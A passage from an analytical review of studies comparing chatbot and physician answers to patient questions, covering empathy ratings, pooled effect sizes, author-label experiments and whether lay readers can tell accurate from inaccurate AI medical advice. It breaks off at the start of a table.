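Some of those replies may still have been poor answers for the person who asked. Patients who already know their doctor often leave out their history, and GPT-4 received only the patient's side of the exchange. Bai and colleagues describe a patient with a history of breast cancer who complained of persistent back pain. The chatbot attributed the pain to muscles and joints, whereas a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. The chatbot also could not ask for missing details, whereas people using one at home can invite it to.

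Only twenty volunteers did the rating, and each rated about 426 consultations with two replies apiece, which must have been tiring. The statistical tests do not account for the ratings coming from so few people. But each volunteer gave only a twentieth of the ratings, so one or two harsh raters could not have produced a 43-point gap.

Raters in another Chinese study chose doctors' answers most often, but these raters were clinicians. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 239 questions about autism from a paid consultation platform and asked three senior physicians to choose among replies from a doctor, GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot. The doctor's reply received 46.9% of the choices, GPT-4's 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's 18.3%. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors on empathy (3.64 against 3.13) but lower on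 usefulness (3.40 against 3.54). Because the two chatbots split 53% of the choices, the doctors might have done better or worse against GPT-4 alone. He and colleagues thought the paid platform partly explained why their result differed from the Reddit study's.

Dermatologists also did better than chatbots in two studies included in Howcroft and colleagues' review of empathy. Reynolds and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with dermatologists who were answering their own patients and had access to their records. Physician raters found the dermatologists clearly more empathetic. Lay raters also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Li and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts. The dermatologists used more of them in total, although Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 used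 more expressions of compassion. Nobody had instructed the model to be empathetic, and the study did not ask anyone which reply they would rather receive. Neither study shows that lay people prefer dermatologists, but the Reynolds study does show that chatbots do not always outscore physicians.

### What the pooled figures can tell us

Howcroft and colleagues found that AI replies scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of 15 studies. When they pooled 13 studies, the standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). They calculated that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply has a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one.

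The two sets of thirteen studies are different. The pooled set leaves out Chen and colleagues' study of cancer questions, which favoured the chatbots, because it tested several models on the same questions. It also omits Li and colleagues' study, which did not report suitable numbers. It includes Reynolds and colleagues' study, which favoured the humans.

An average like 0.87 is most useful when the studies are all measuring roughly the same thing. Researchers check this with a statistic called *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies and how much is chance:

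*I*² = (*Q* − *df*) ÷ *Q*

*Q* measures how far the studies' results lie from their average, with precise studies counting for more. The degrees of freedom (*df*) are the number of studies minus one, which is 12 for these 13 studies. If chance were the only source of variation, *Q* would also average 12. The published effect sizes give a *Q* of about 386, so *I*², the share of *Q* in excess of 12, is 374 ÷ 386, or 97%. Chance therefore explains almost none of the spread. The individual results range from −0.99, in the dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues, to 2.08, in a comparison of GPT-4 with hospital staff who answer complaints.

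The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 therefore describes the average of very different studies and is a poor guide to the result of the next one. Based on the same 13 results, the effect in a new study would be expected to fall between about −0.4 and 2.2, which could mean anything from a moderate advantage for the doctors to a very large one for the chatbot.

When studies differ this much, the usual method of pooling also gives them nearly equal weight, whatever their size. The 1,133 patients in the study by Maida and colleagues count for about 9% of the average, and the three physicians in the study by He and colleagues count for about 8%. Maida and colleagues' result was 0.15, the smallest lead for ChatGPT in the set.

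Theirs was also the only one of the 15 studies to use a validated empathy scale, which has ten items covering qualities such as listening and understanding. Most of the others asked a single question, and the wording varied. Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, so a reply could score well for being polite. The large gaps all come from unvalidated measures, but one study with a validated scale isn't enough to prove that single questions exaggerate the chatbot's lead, since that study also had unusually careful human answers.

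This point got lost when the results reached the public. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article for general readers, review co-author Howick (2025) described the raters as using validated assessment tools, though he made clear that none of the studies had measured harms.

Another problem is that nobody in the 15 studies rated a reply to their own question. Only seven of the studies had any patients or lay people among the raters, and the others relied on clinicians, students or researchers. The figure of 0.87 is therefore not an estimate of what patients prefer. It could be too high or too low, because patients and clinicians don't always respond alike. In a study of questions about lupus by Xu and colleagues (2024), which Howcroft and colleagues also include, patients rated GPT-4's English answers 1.32 points out of 10 higher than rheumatologists' answers. For Chinese answers,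 the patients' gap was 0.18 and could have been chance. Rheumatologists who rated the same answers showed the reverse pattern, rating GPT-4 clearly higher only in Chinese.

Even patients reading about their own illness are judging a reply to someone else. A frightened patient may care more about whether the doctor knows them, or may just want to be told whether to come in. In only two of the 15 studies did professionals write the human replies to their own patients with the records at hand. The standardized differences were 0.48 and −0.99, both well below the average of 0.87. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, and the lay raters at Stanford preferred the AI to patients' own clinicians by a wide margin.

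Richter (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a similar average with fewer studies. The review covers ten studies and pools four of them, for a difference of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60) and an *I*² of 73%. It is not fully independent of Howcroft and colleagues' review, because three of the four pooled studies, those by Armbruster, Maida and He and their colleagues, are in both.

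The reviews seem to differ on the results of those three studies. Howcroft and colleagues list differences of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for them. Richter's fourth study, by Yan and colleagues (2025), compared ChatGPT with specialists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found almost identical empathy scores, 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. Averaging 1.44, 0.15, 0.80 and zero gives about 0.6, and pooling with roughly equal weights would give a similar result, so Richter must have used larger values for at least some of the studies. Richter reports that some measures of spread had to be estimated, which may be part of the reason. Until someone reconciles the figures, the estimate by Howcroft and colleagues is the better one to use because it rests on more studies and they published each result.

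Most of the comparisons involved one question and one reply, but Yan and colleagues also used excerpts from longer exchanges between patients and doctors. In those, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic and worse overall than the doctors. Together with the results for the cancer messages, this suggests that single questions make the chatbot look better, although in both cases ChatGPT was replying within a conversation that a doctor had conducted.

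### Patients who talked to the chatbot themselves

All the pooled studies in both reviews used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models people consult now. Better models might widen the chatbot's lead, and patients who can ask follow-up questions might see the chatbot differently from people who read one finished reply.

One recent study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), did let patients judge a conversation about their own health. Patients at a primary care clinic talked to AMIE, an experimental diagnostic chatbot from Google, before they saw their physician. Patients and blinded physicians then rated how well it understood and addressed the patient's concerns, its empathy, and its care for the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings than the patients on all four measures. Fewer than half of the patients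 felt that the system appeared honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential. But patients' attitudes to AI became more trusting after the conversation and stayed that way after they had seen their physician.

The researchers did not compare AMIE's replies with a doctor's, so the study cannot show which the patients would have preferred. It does add to the signs that clinicians may give higher ratings than patients. The specialists in Ludwigshafen also gave ChatGPT a higher empathy score than the patients did, though they scored the doctors more generously as well.

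Such gaps may arise partly because patients and clinicians compare the chatbot with different things. In interviews and ratings about type 2 diabetes, *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) found that patients compared AI with having no information at all, while physicians compared it with good clinical practice. An answer could therefore satisfy a patient but alarm a physician who noticed what was missing. The two groups did not rate the same replies, so this explains a difference in outlook better than a difference in scores. The patients also did not treat the chatbot as their doctor's equal. One patient said of disagreements between the two, "I will always follow the doctor".

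There is almost no evidence on spoken consultations. The nearest case is a randomised trial at a hospital reception in China by Wan and colleagues (2024), which Howcroft and colleagues include. Software turned patients' speech into text for a system built on GPT-3.5, a nurse supervised the answers, and the software read them aloud. The system scored higher on empathy than nurses working alone, with a standardized difference of 0.79. But the raters read transcripts, so they did not judge how the nurses or the software sounded. Howcroft and colleagues suggest testing telephone appointments next, since these make up about a quarter of all consultations with British general practitioners.

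## Is it the length, the tone or the supposed author that wins the rating?

The rating depends mostly on the text. Changing the name attached to a medical reply affected its ratings less than the writing did, and replies labelled as a chatbot's were rated lower. The effects of length and tone are harder to separate because the chatbot's replies were both longer and warmer.

Blinding alone cannot separate the effect of the writing from that of the supposed author, because raters who aren't told who wrote a reply may assume it was a doctor. Ruben and colleagues therefore told raters who wrote each reply, but gave a false author in about half of the planned conditions.

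### The same replies under true and false names

Ruben and colleagues randomly drew 65 of the 195 Reddit exchanges and varied the stated author of each reply independently of the real one. Some participants read ChatGPT's reply attributed to a chatbot, while others read the same reply attributed to a physician. The researchers did the same with the physicians' replies. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and gave five ratings from 1 to 5. They rated the reply's quality and empathy, how good it was, how much they trusted it, and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way (liking).

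| Rating | ChatGPT's text, physician label | ChatGPT's text, chatbot label | Physician's text, physician label | Physician's text, chatbot label | Gain from ChatGPT's text | Gain from physician label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Liking | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
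| Goodness | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The last two columns are averages calculated from the four published scores. For trust they describe the results completely. Physicians' replies under a chatbot label got the lowest score, 2.76, and every other trust score follows from it:

trust = 2.76 + 0.82 × *T* + 0.36 × *L*

Physicians' replies labelled as a chatbot's got a rating of 2.76. ChatGPT's replies under the same label rated 0.82 higher, at 3.58. Labelling ChatGPT's replies as a physician's added another 0.36, bringing them to 3.94. The physician label also added 0.36 to the rating of physicians' own replies.

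When both replies carried their true labels, ChatGPT still led on trust, 3.58 to 3.12, but its 0.46-point lead was little more than half the 0.82-point gap between the two texts under the same label. The label lowered the other ratings less, especially quality, which fell by only 0.19 points. Readers seem to have judged quality by the reply itself and given more weight to the author when deciding whether to believe it.

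The two effects are slightly less additive for ratings other than trust. On liking, for example, the physician label added 0.41 points to ChatGPT's text but only 0.19 to the physicians' text. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The analysis used each reply's average score under each label, and under the chatbot label fewer than four people, on average, rated each reply.

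The group that saw a chatbot label was small because of the study's checks. The researchers recruited 2,484 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites for paid online tasks, and kept 1,454 after removing anyone who failed an attention question, could not summarise the patient's question, or misremembered the stated author. Only 476 of them had seen a chatbot label, compared with 978 who had seen a physician label. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed about 62% of the people with a chatbot label and 21% of those with a physician label. Ruben and colleagues give no reason for the imbalance. Perhaps participants knew the question came from a forum called AskDocs and kept assuming that a doctor had answered. The label effect of 0.36 therefore applies to people who noticed and remembered the label, and it could be smaller in everyday use, where many would not.

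### What ChatGPT's text had more of

To find out what readers were responding to, Ruben and colleagues had eleven trained students score the replies on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six students scored each reply, without knowing that a chatbot had written some of the replies.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
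| Personalised, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured, with steps to take | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validates the patient's feelings | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
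| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The texts differed more in whether they seemed unhurried, picked up the details of the patient's message and set out what to do next than in validation, praise or reassurance, the sympathetic phrases people tend to notice in chatbot prose. Most of those first features take space, so a doctor who writes 52 words can hardly avoid seeming rushed to a student who has just read a 200-word reply.

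A feature can differ between two sets of replies without being the reason readers prefer one set. Ruben and colleagues checked this for empathy by grouping features that tended to occur together and testing whether the groups predicted the lay ratings. ChatGPT's replies got higher empathy scores when they had more validation, reassurance, listening and similar features, and also when they seemed unhurried and collaborative. Together, the feature groups explained 22% of the variation in empathy scores for ChatGPT's replies and 62% for the physicians' replies, where warmth and structure predicted the scores. So the students' list explains fairly well why one doctor's reply seemed kinder than another, but leaves most of the differences between ChatGPT's replies unexplained. The researchers did not run the same analysis for trust, so nobody knows which features account for the 0.82 points.

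In the Stanford study of messages to real clinics, Kim and colleagues found that lay satisfaction rose with the length of the clinicians' brief replies but not with the length of the AI's much longer ones. Extreme brevity may lower satisfaction, as Kim and colleagues suggested, and extra words may stop helping once a reply seems complete. This would also fit the Reddit study, where the chatbot's lead was smallest against the doctors' longest replies. Length is probably not the only factor, though, since patients' relatives in the Alzheimer's study preferred GPT answers that were only slightly longer than the neurologists'.

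None of the label experiments crossed length with tone. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving raters short and long versions of the same advice, each in a warm and a plain style, as Ruben and colleagues crossed text with label.

### The replies that asked a question

Before drawing their sample, Ruben and colleagues excluded 12 of the original 195 cases because a reply asked the patient for more information, which implied that the conversation continued. This makes sense for an experiment in which people rate one finished answer. But asking for missing information is often the right thing for a doctor to do, particularly when the doctor does not know the patient's history.

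Excluding the twelve replies that asked a question instead of answering probably did not affect the averages much. They are 6% of the total, so even if readers had scored them two points lower than the rest, the average would have dropped by only about 0.12. The exclusion matters more for what we can learn from the ratings about good medical communication. Readers might have found a question attentive, or they might have been annoyed at getting no answer. If they were annoyed, readers rating single replies favor a confident answer over a necessary question, and a company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would teach it not to ask.

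### Does the label matter when the words are identical?

Ruben and colleagues compared two texts that differed in many ways. Other researchers have changed only the label on the same text, which better isolates the effect of the supposed author.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two such experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges on colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. GPT-3.5 drafted the replies, and a physician edited and checked them. One group was told that a physician had written the advice, another that an AI had, and a third, correctly, that a physician and an AI had written it together.

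In the first experiment, advice labelled as coming from a physician scored higher than advice labelled as coming from AI on reliability (*d* = 0.28) and empathy (*d* = 0.27). The second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, had similar results, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI was involved. Labels made no difference to how easy the advice was to understand. The reliability effect is small, since a randomly chosen reader who saw the physician label would give a higher score than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time.

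The joint label did no better than the AI label. This is awkward for hospitals that want chatbots to draft replies for doctors to check, since patients may mark down a checked reply as much as an unchecked one. But Reis and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people trusted a human-AI team more when they were assured that the human would make the decision. Patients may therefore respond quite differently to a reply described as "decided by a doctor" than to one described as "revised by a doctor".

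Reis and colleagues also tested behaviour more directly by letting participants save a link, at the end of the second experiment, to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so in both the physician and the AI groups, and 23% in the joint group, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who were told the advice came from AI rated it lower but were about as interested in trying the platform. However, saving a link takes one click and does not show that anyone would follow the advice.

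At Duke, Cavalier and colleagues told one group nothing about the author. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with an AI label than with a human label and 0.09 points lower than with no label. The human label and no label did not differ significantly, and Cavalier and colleagues think this may be because patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. The chatbot's text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, so using an AI label instead of a human one offset a little less than half of that gain, much as it did for trust in Ruben and colleagues' study.

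Cavalier and colleagues expected patients to mind AI less for a prescription refill than for a possible cancer. They found no such difference, though they acknowledge the sample may have been too small to detect one.

The most recent of these experiments, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), used July 2025 data from 1,502 American participants. They read advice from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human nurse's advice scored 3.53 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Describing the AI as medically trained did not make its advice seem more credible than ChatGPT's. The human nurse's lead over each AI was roughly a third of a standard deviation, similar to what Reis and colleagues had found.

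Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice itself. Half of the participants read expected advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs. The gap between expected and surprising advice was 0.48 for chest pain and 0.20 for a question about diet and cholesterol.

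Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than its source. Their results support this for ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, which fell by 0.28 points on a four-point scale when the advice was surprising and by about 0.15 when it carried an AI label. For credibility ratings, the two effects were about equal.

All three studies that varied both the label and the content (Ruben et al., Cavalier et al. and Landrum et al.) found no significant evidence that the label changed how readers responded to the content. An AI label seems to lower the score of every reply by a similar amount, which makes people a little more cautious but does not help them tell a better reply from a worse one. None of these studies tested wrong answers. The experiment that used answers physicians had marked inaccurate did, and it also tested the effect of a label.

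Raters can also supply a label themselves. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it, then guessed whether the writer was an AI or an expert. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. That belief may have raised the ratings, but it is just as possible that clinicians concluded an expert had written the advice because they liked it, and the guesses alone are not enough to tell which.

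### Why the polls sound so different

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports from the June survey that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% are comfortable. About half expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. It seems odd that people from the same public would rate a chatbot's replies above a doctor's.

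Part of the explanation is that a poll about "AI" in healthcare gives people only a label, which consistently counted against the chatbot in the label experiments. Blinded studies give people the text without the label, and readers favour the chatbot's text. The same person can distrust AI in a poll and like its answers in a blinded study without contradiction. If readers typically assume a human author, as the Duke patients did, the chatbot's answers in blinded studies also get some of the credit that people give to doctors.

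Poll respondents also probably think of their own doctor, while Ruben and colleagues' participants read a short note by an anonymous volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, based on an October 2025 survey, reports that 65% of people who get health information from healthcare providers call it highly accurate, compared with 18% of those who get it from chatbots. That gap of 47 percentage points is much wider than the small effect of a label in the experiments, where readers also had a reply to judge.

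Yam and colleagues asked about tasks that affect a patient's care, which differs from reading an answer on a screen. Many people who object to an AI making a diagnosis may be happy to have one explain a lab result. They are generally open to AI doing medical tasks if a human reviews its work.

Polls also include many people who never use chatbots for health. In KFF's winter poll, only 18% of adults who had not used AI for physical health trusted its health information, compared with 69% of those who had. Experience may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. Landrum and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI gave higher ratings to all the sources, including the human nurse, which suggests that they differ from other people in more than their opinion of chatbots.

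Even users are less enthusiastic than the headline figures suggest. They may use a chatbot regularly because it is fast and clear, but have a fairly modest opinion of its accuracy. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 23% of people who got health information from chatbots called it not too accurate or not at all accurate, slightly more than the 18% who called it highly accurate. About six in ten were in between. They were more positive about its convenience (48%) and how easy it was to understand (41%). In KFF's winter poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. Asked for their major reasons for turning to AI, 65% of users named quick information or support, and only 18% said they felt the information was as reliable as a provider's.

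Some groups view AI more favorably than others do. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more participants agreed, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not hold for ChatGPT. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. For these people, an AI label might lower ratings only a little, or even raise them.

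Most people want to see the label, whatever it does to their ratings. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI in their care. Cavalier and colleagues argue that health systems should disclose AI use, since 78% of ratings were still positive with an AI label, compared with 82% with a human one. They asked the Duke patients to rank five wordings of the disclosure. The most popular, ranked first by a third of patients, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting this wording, which puts the doctor first and does not mention AI. The researchers had not tested how it affects patients' ratings.

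## Do lay people trust wrong medical answers as much as right ones?

In the most often cited study, lay people trusted wrong answers slightly less than right ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians rate the accuracy of AI answers and then showed them to people without medical training. Participants accepted 95% of the more accurate answers as valid and 87% of the less accurate ones.

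*NEJM AI* published the study in May 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). The new title drops the preprint's claim that people view AI answers "to be as valid as doctors". The preprint's supplement has the most relevant statistics, including a direct comparison of the accurate and inaccurate answers.

### 150 questions and an early GPT-3

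Shekar and colleagues took 150 anonymous questions and the doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, a telemedicine website where registered physicians answer questions from the public. The questions covered six areas, including symptoms, surgery and medicines, with 25 from each. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, with its default settings.

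One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. Lung reduction is an elective operation that does not treat an acute problem. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone who had never heard of the condition would find nothing obviously wrong with either reply.

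Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco marked each of the 150 AI answers Yes, Maybe or No for accuracy, knowing that an AI had written them. The researchers scored these marks as 3, 2 and 1 and added up the four scores for each answer. They classed the 84 answers (56%) that totaled 10 or more as "high accuracy" and the 66 (44%) that totaled 9 or less as "low accuracy".

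The researchers then picked 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 of the doctors' answers, and used these 90 in three online experiments with about 100 participants each. Every participant read ten random answers.

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the accurate AI answers and 50% for the inaccurate ones, about what chance would give. They were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at close to 4 out of 5.

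The answers were too similar in length for it to reveal which came from the AI or to explain the AI's higher scores. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the accurate AI answers 44 and the inaccurate ones 40, whereas ChatGPT's replies in the Reddit study were four times as long as the doctors'. Participants did find the doctors' answers harder to follow, and some doctors had clearly written in a hurry. One answer about taping an athlete's fingers contains several misspellings, and another begins by copying out the patient's question. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* noted that doctors on such forums are mostly volunteers, who probably aim to be useful rather than to write the best answer they can. Some of GPT-3's advantage may therefore come from tidier prose.

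### What people made of the answers

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told who had written them. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and all the other ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
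| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

On nearly every measure, the inaccurate AI answers scored between the doctors' answers and the accurate AI answers. The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness. The differences among the three groups in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

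The preprint's abstract goes further than this table allows in claiming that participants showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. The physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, none of which measures harm. Nobody recorded which of the patients needed medical attention either, so the data can't show that anyone would have sought it unnecessarily.

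### What a lay verdict is worth

The validity figures allow a more practical test of how well lay people tell right answers from wrong ones. They let us estimate how likely it is that the physicians would call one of GPT-3's answers accurate if a lay reader judged it valid.

Take 100 answers, of which 56 are accurate and 44 are not. Lay readers accept 95% of the 56, which is about 53 answers. They also accept 87% of the 44, which is about 38. That makes 91 accepted answers, of which 53 are accurate:

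chance that an accepted answer is accurate = (0.56 × 0.95) ÷ (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) = 0.532 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 58%

Before anyone read the answer, the chance was 56%. The reader's approval has added two percentage points.

Rejection is more informative than acceptance. Readers reject roughly nine answers in 100, and about three of those nine are accurate, so an answer judged "not valid" has a 33% chance of being accurate, compared with 56% for all answers. Lay readers notice some errors, but they reject so few answers that they miss most of the inaccurate ones.

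Lay approval adds little evidence that an answer is accurate, even with a better model. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a study in which nine physicians rated answers from later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as nearly 76% accurate. If lay readers accepted accurate and inaccurate answers from those models at the same rates as GPT-3's, their approval would raise the chance that an answer was accurate from 76% to 78%. Readers would be much safer than with GPT-3, almost entirely because the models were better.

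### "No significant difference" is not equality

Shekar and colleagues wrote that people rated AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers, whatever the AI answers' accuracy. Their main text compares each kind of AI answer with doctors' answers, and the supplement compares high-accuracy AI answers with low-accuracy ones. Ratings of these two groups did not differ significantly at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trust and 0.18 for completeness), so the study did not establish that people can tell them apart.

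The study also did not establish that lay people can't tell inaccurate answers from accurate ones. They rated their trust in inaccurate AI answers 0.20 points lower than in accurate AI answers and 0.21 points higher than in doctors' answers, and neither difference was significant. But these two results can't both mean equal trust, because accurate AI answers scored 0.41 points higher than doctors' answers, a clearly significant difference.

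The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 0.45 points for the trust gap between accurate and inaccurate AI answers. The upper end is as large as the gap between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers, so the data are consistent with lay people not distinguishing accurate from inaccurate answers at all, or doing so moderately. The p-values are also corrected for multiple comparisons, and without that correction the p-value for validity is about 0.06. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a gap would count as none, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

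The third experiment, with 100 new participants, found nearly the same gap. Averaged over its three groups, participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid and 88% of the inaccurate ones, which again works out at 58%. The trust gap was 0.24 points. The small difference is therefore probably real for these answers. But participants rated the same 90 answers in both experiments, so any oddities in those answers would have affected both results.

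Differences between the questions may have affected the comparison. GPT-3 answered each question once, so the accurate and inaccurate answers belonged to different questions. GPT-3 may have made more mistakes on harder questions, and lay people may find answers to those questions more or less believable regardless of their accuracy. Having an accurate and an inaccurate answer to each question would have removed this problem.

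### How wrong were the wrong answers?

The physicians rated an answer "No" if it included inaccurate information and "Maybe" if the information was "up for debate" or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one Yes and three Maybes totals 9 and counts as low accuracy, although no physician found an error in it. The low-accuracy group therefore mixes wrong answers with debatable ones, and the paper does not show how lay people rated the wrong ones alone.

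The scoring rule is also unclear for answers with three Yeses and one No. According to the main text, a high-accuracy answer could not have any No, but these answers score 10, which the paper's score table counts as high.

Later papers state this finding much more firmly. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which introduces a trust questionnaire, cites Shekar and colleagues as showing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than clinicians', "even when the AI advice is demonstrably incorrect". The participants in that study were members of an online panel, not patients. The AI's lead over the doctors was not significant for the low-accuracy answers, and some of those answers may have contained nothing incorrect. The TAIGHA paper also describes participants as less likely to challenge AI guidance. The closest thing Shekar and colleagues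 measured was whether people would look for more information, and on that measure the inaccurate AI answers and the doctors' answers scored almost the same, 3.88 and 3.94.

Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that four physicians is a small number, but they do not consider this critical because they reduced the scores to two categories. This reasoning is weak, since two categories can make a single vote matter more. An answer with two Yeses and two Maybes counts as high accuracy, but it would count as low accuracy if one physician changed a Yes to a Maybe.

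### What the physicians knew

The physicians who set the labels knew they were reading AI answers. Shekar and colleagues later checked whether this affected the ratings. Three of the original four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and three of them read each answer. The sum of three physicians' marks ranges from 3 to 9.

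| Physicians | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Did not know the source | 8.24 | 8.11 |

Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Those who knew it scored the AI's answers more than a point lower. They gave the doctors' answers nearly the same score as the other group did, so they were not just stricter in general.

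Under blinded rating, at most about 17% of the AI answers would have counted as low accuracy, compared with 44% when the physicians knew the source. The blinded scores for the AI averaged 8.11 with a standard deviation of 0.96, and the paper's low-accuracy cut-off for three physicians is 6. The 17% limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, which restricts how much of any distribution can lie far below its average. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the rule for three physicians is a little more lenient than the one for four, but the blinded panel clearly rated GPT-3 higher.

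Shekar and colleagues attribute the difference to physician bias, and they may be right. A physician who expects an AI to make things up may doubt a debatable statement that they would accept from a colleague. But a suspicious physician may also read more carefully and catch errors that the blinded physicians missed. The scores alone cannot show whether the difference comes from bias or closer reading, but checking each claim against clinical guidelines could have.

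If the blinded physicians were right, many of the "low accuracy" answers were fine, and the participants who trusted them were not overtrusting. Participants may also have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the 58% suggests, because errors in the labels would lower their score. If the suspicious physicians were right, the labels are correct, and the concern that lay people overtrust wrong answers remains.

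Nobody sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy before showing them to lay people, so the main comparison is between GPT-3's less accurate answers and an unsorted set from HealthTap. That set probably included some poor answers, since the informed physicians' scores varied much more for the doctors' answers than for the AI's (standard deviations of 1.58 and 0.90). The next step would be to split the doctors' answers by accuracy too. If lay people trusted the doctors' bad answers as much as their good ones, the problem would be how they judge medical advice in general, not just advice from GPT-3.

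### Imagining a doctor

Participants in the second experiment did not know who had written the answers, but the questionnaire strongly hinted at a doctor. Before rating whether they would follow the advice, they read the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." The same instruction came before the items on searching for more information and seeking medical attention. The score of 3.85 out of 5 for willingness to follow inaccurate answers therefore measures how willing participants would be to follow them if their own doctor had given them. Since each person rated ten answers in a row, the wording may also have affected the trust ratings from the second answer onward.

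The third experiment helps here because participants did read a source label. At the start, the survey told them that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the real source was. These are the average trust ratings:

| Answers | Label "doctor" | Label "AI" | Label "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
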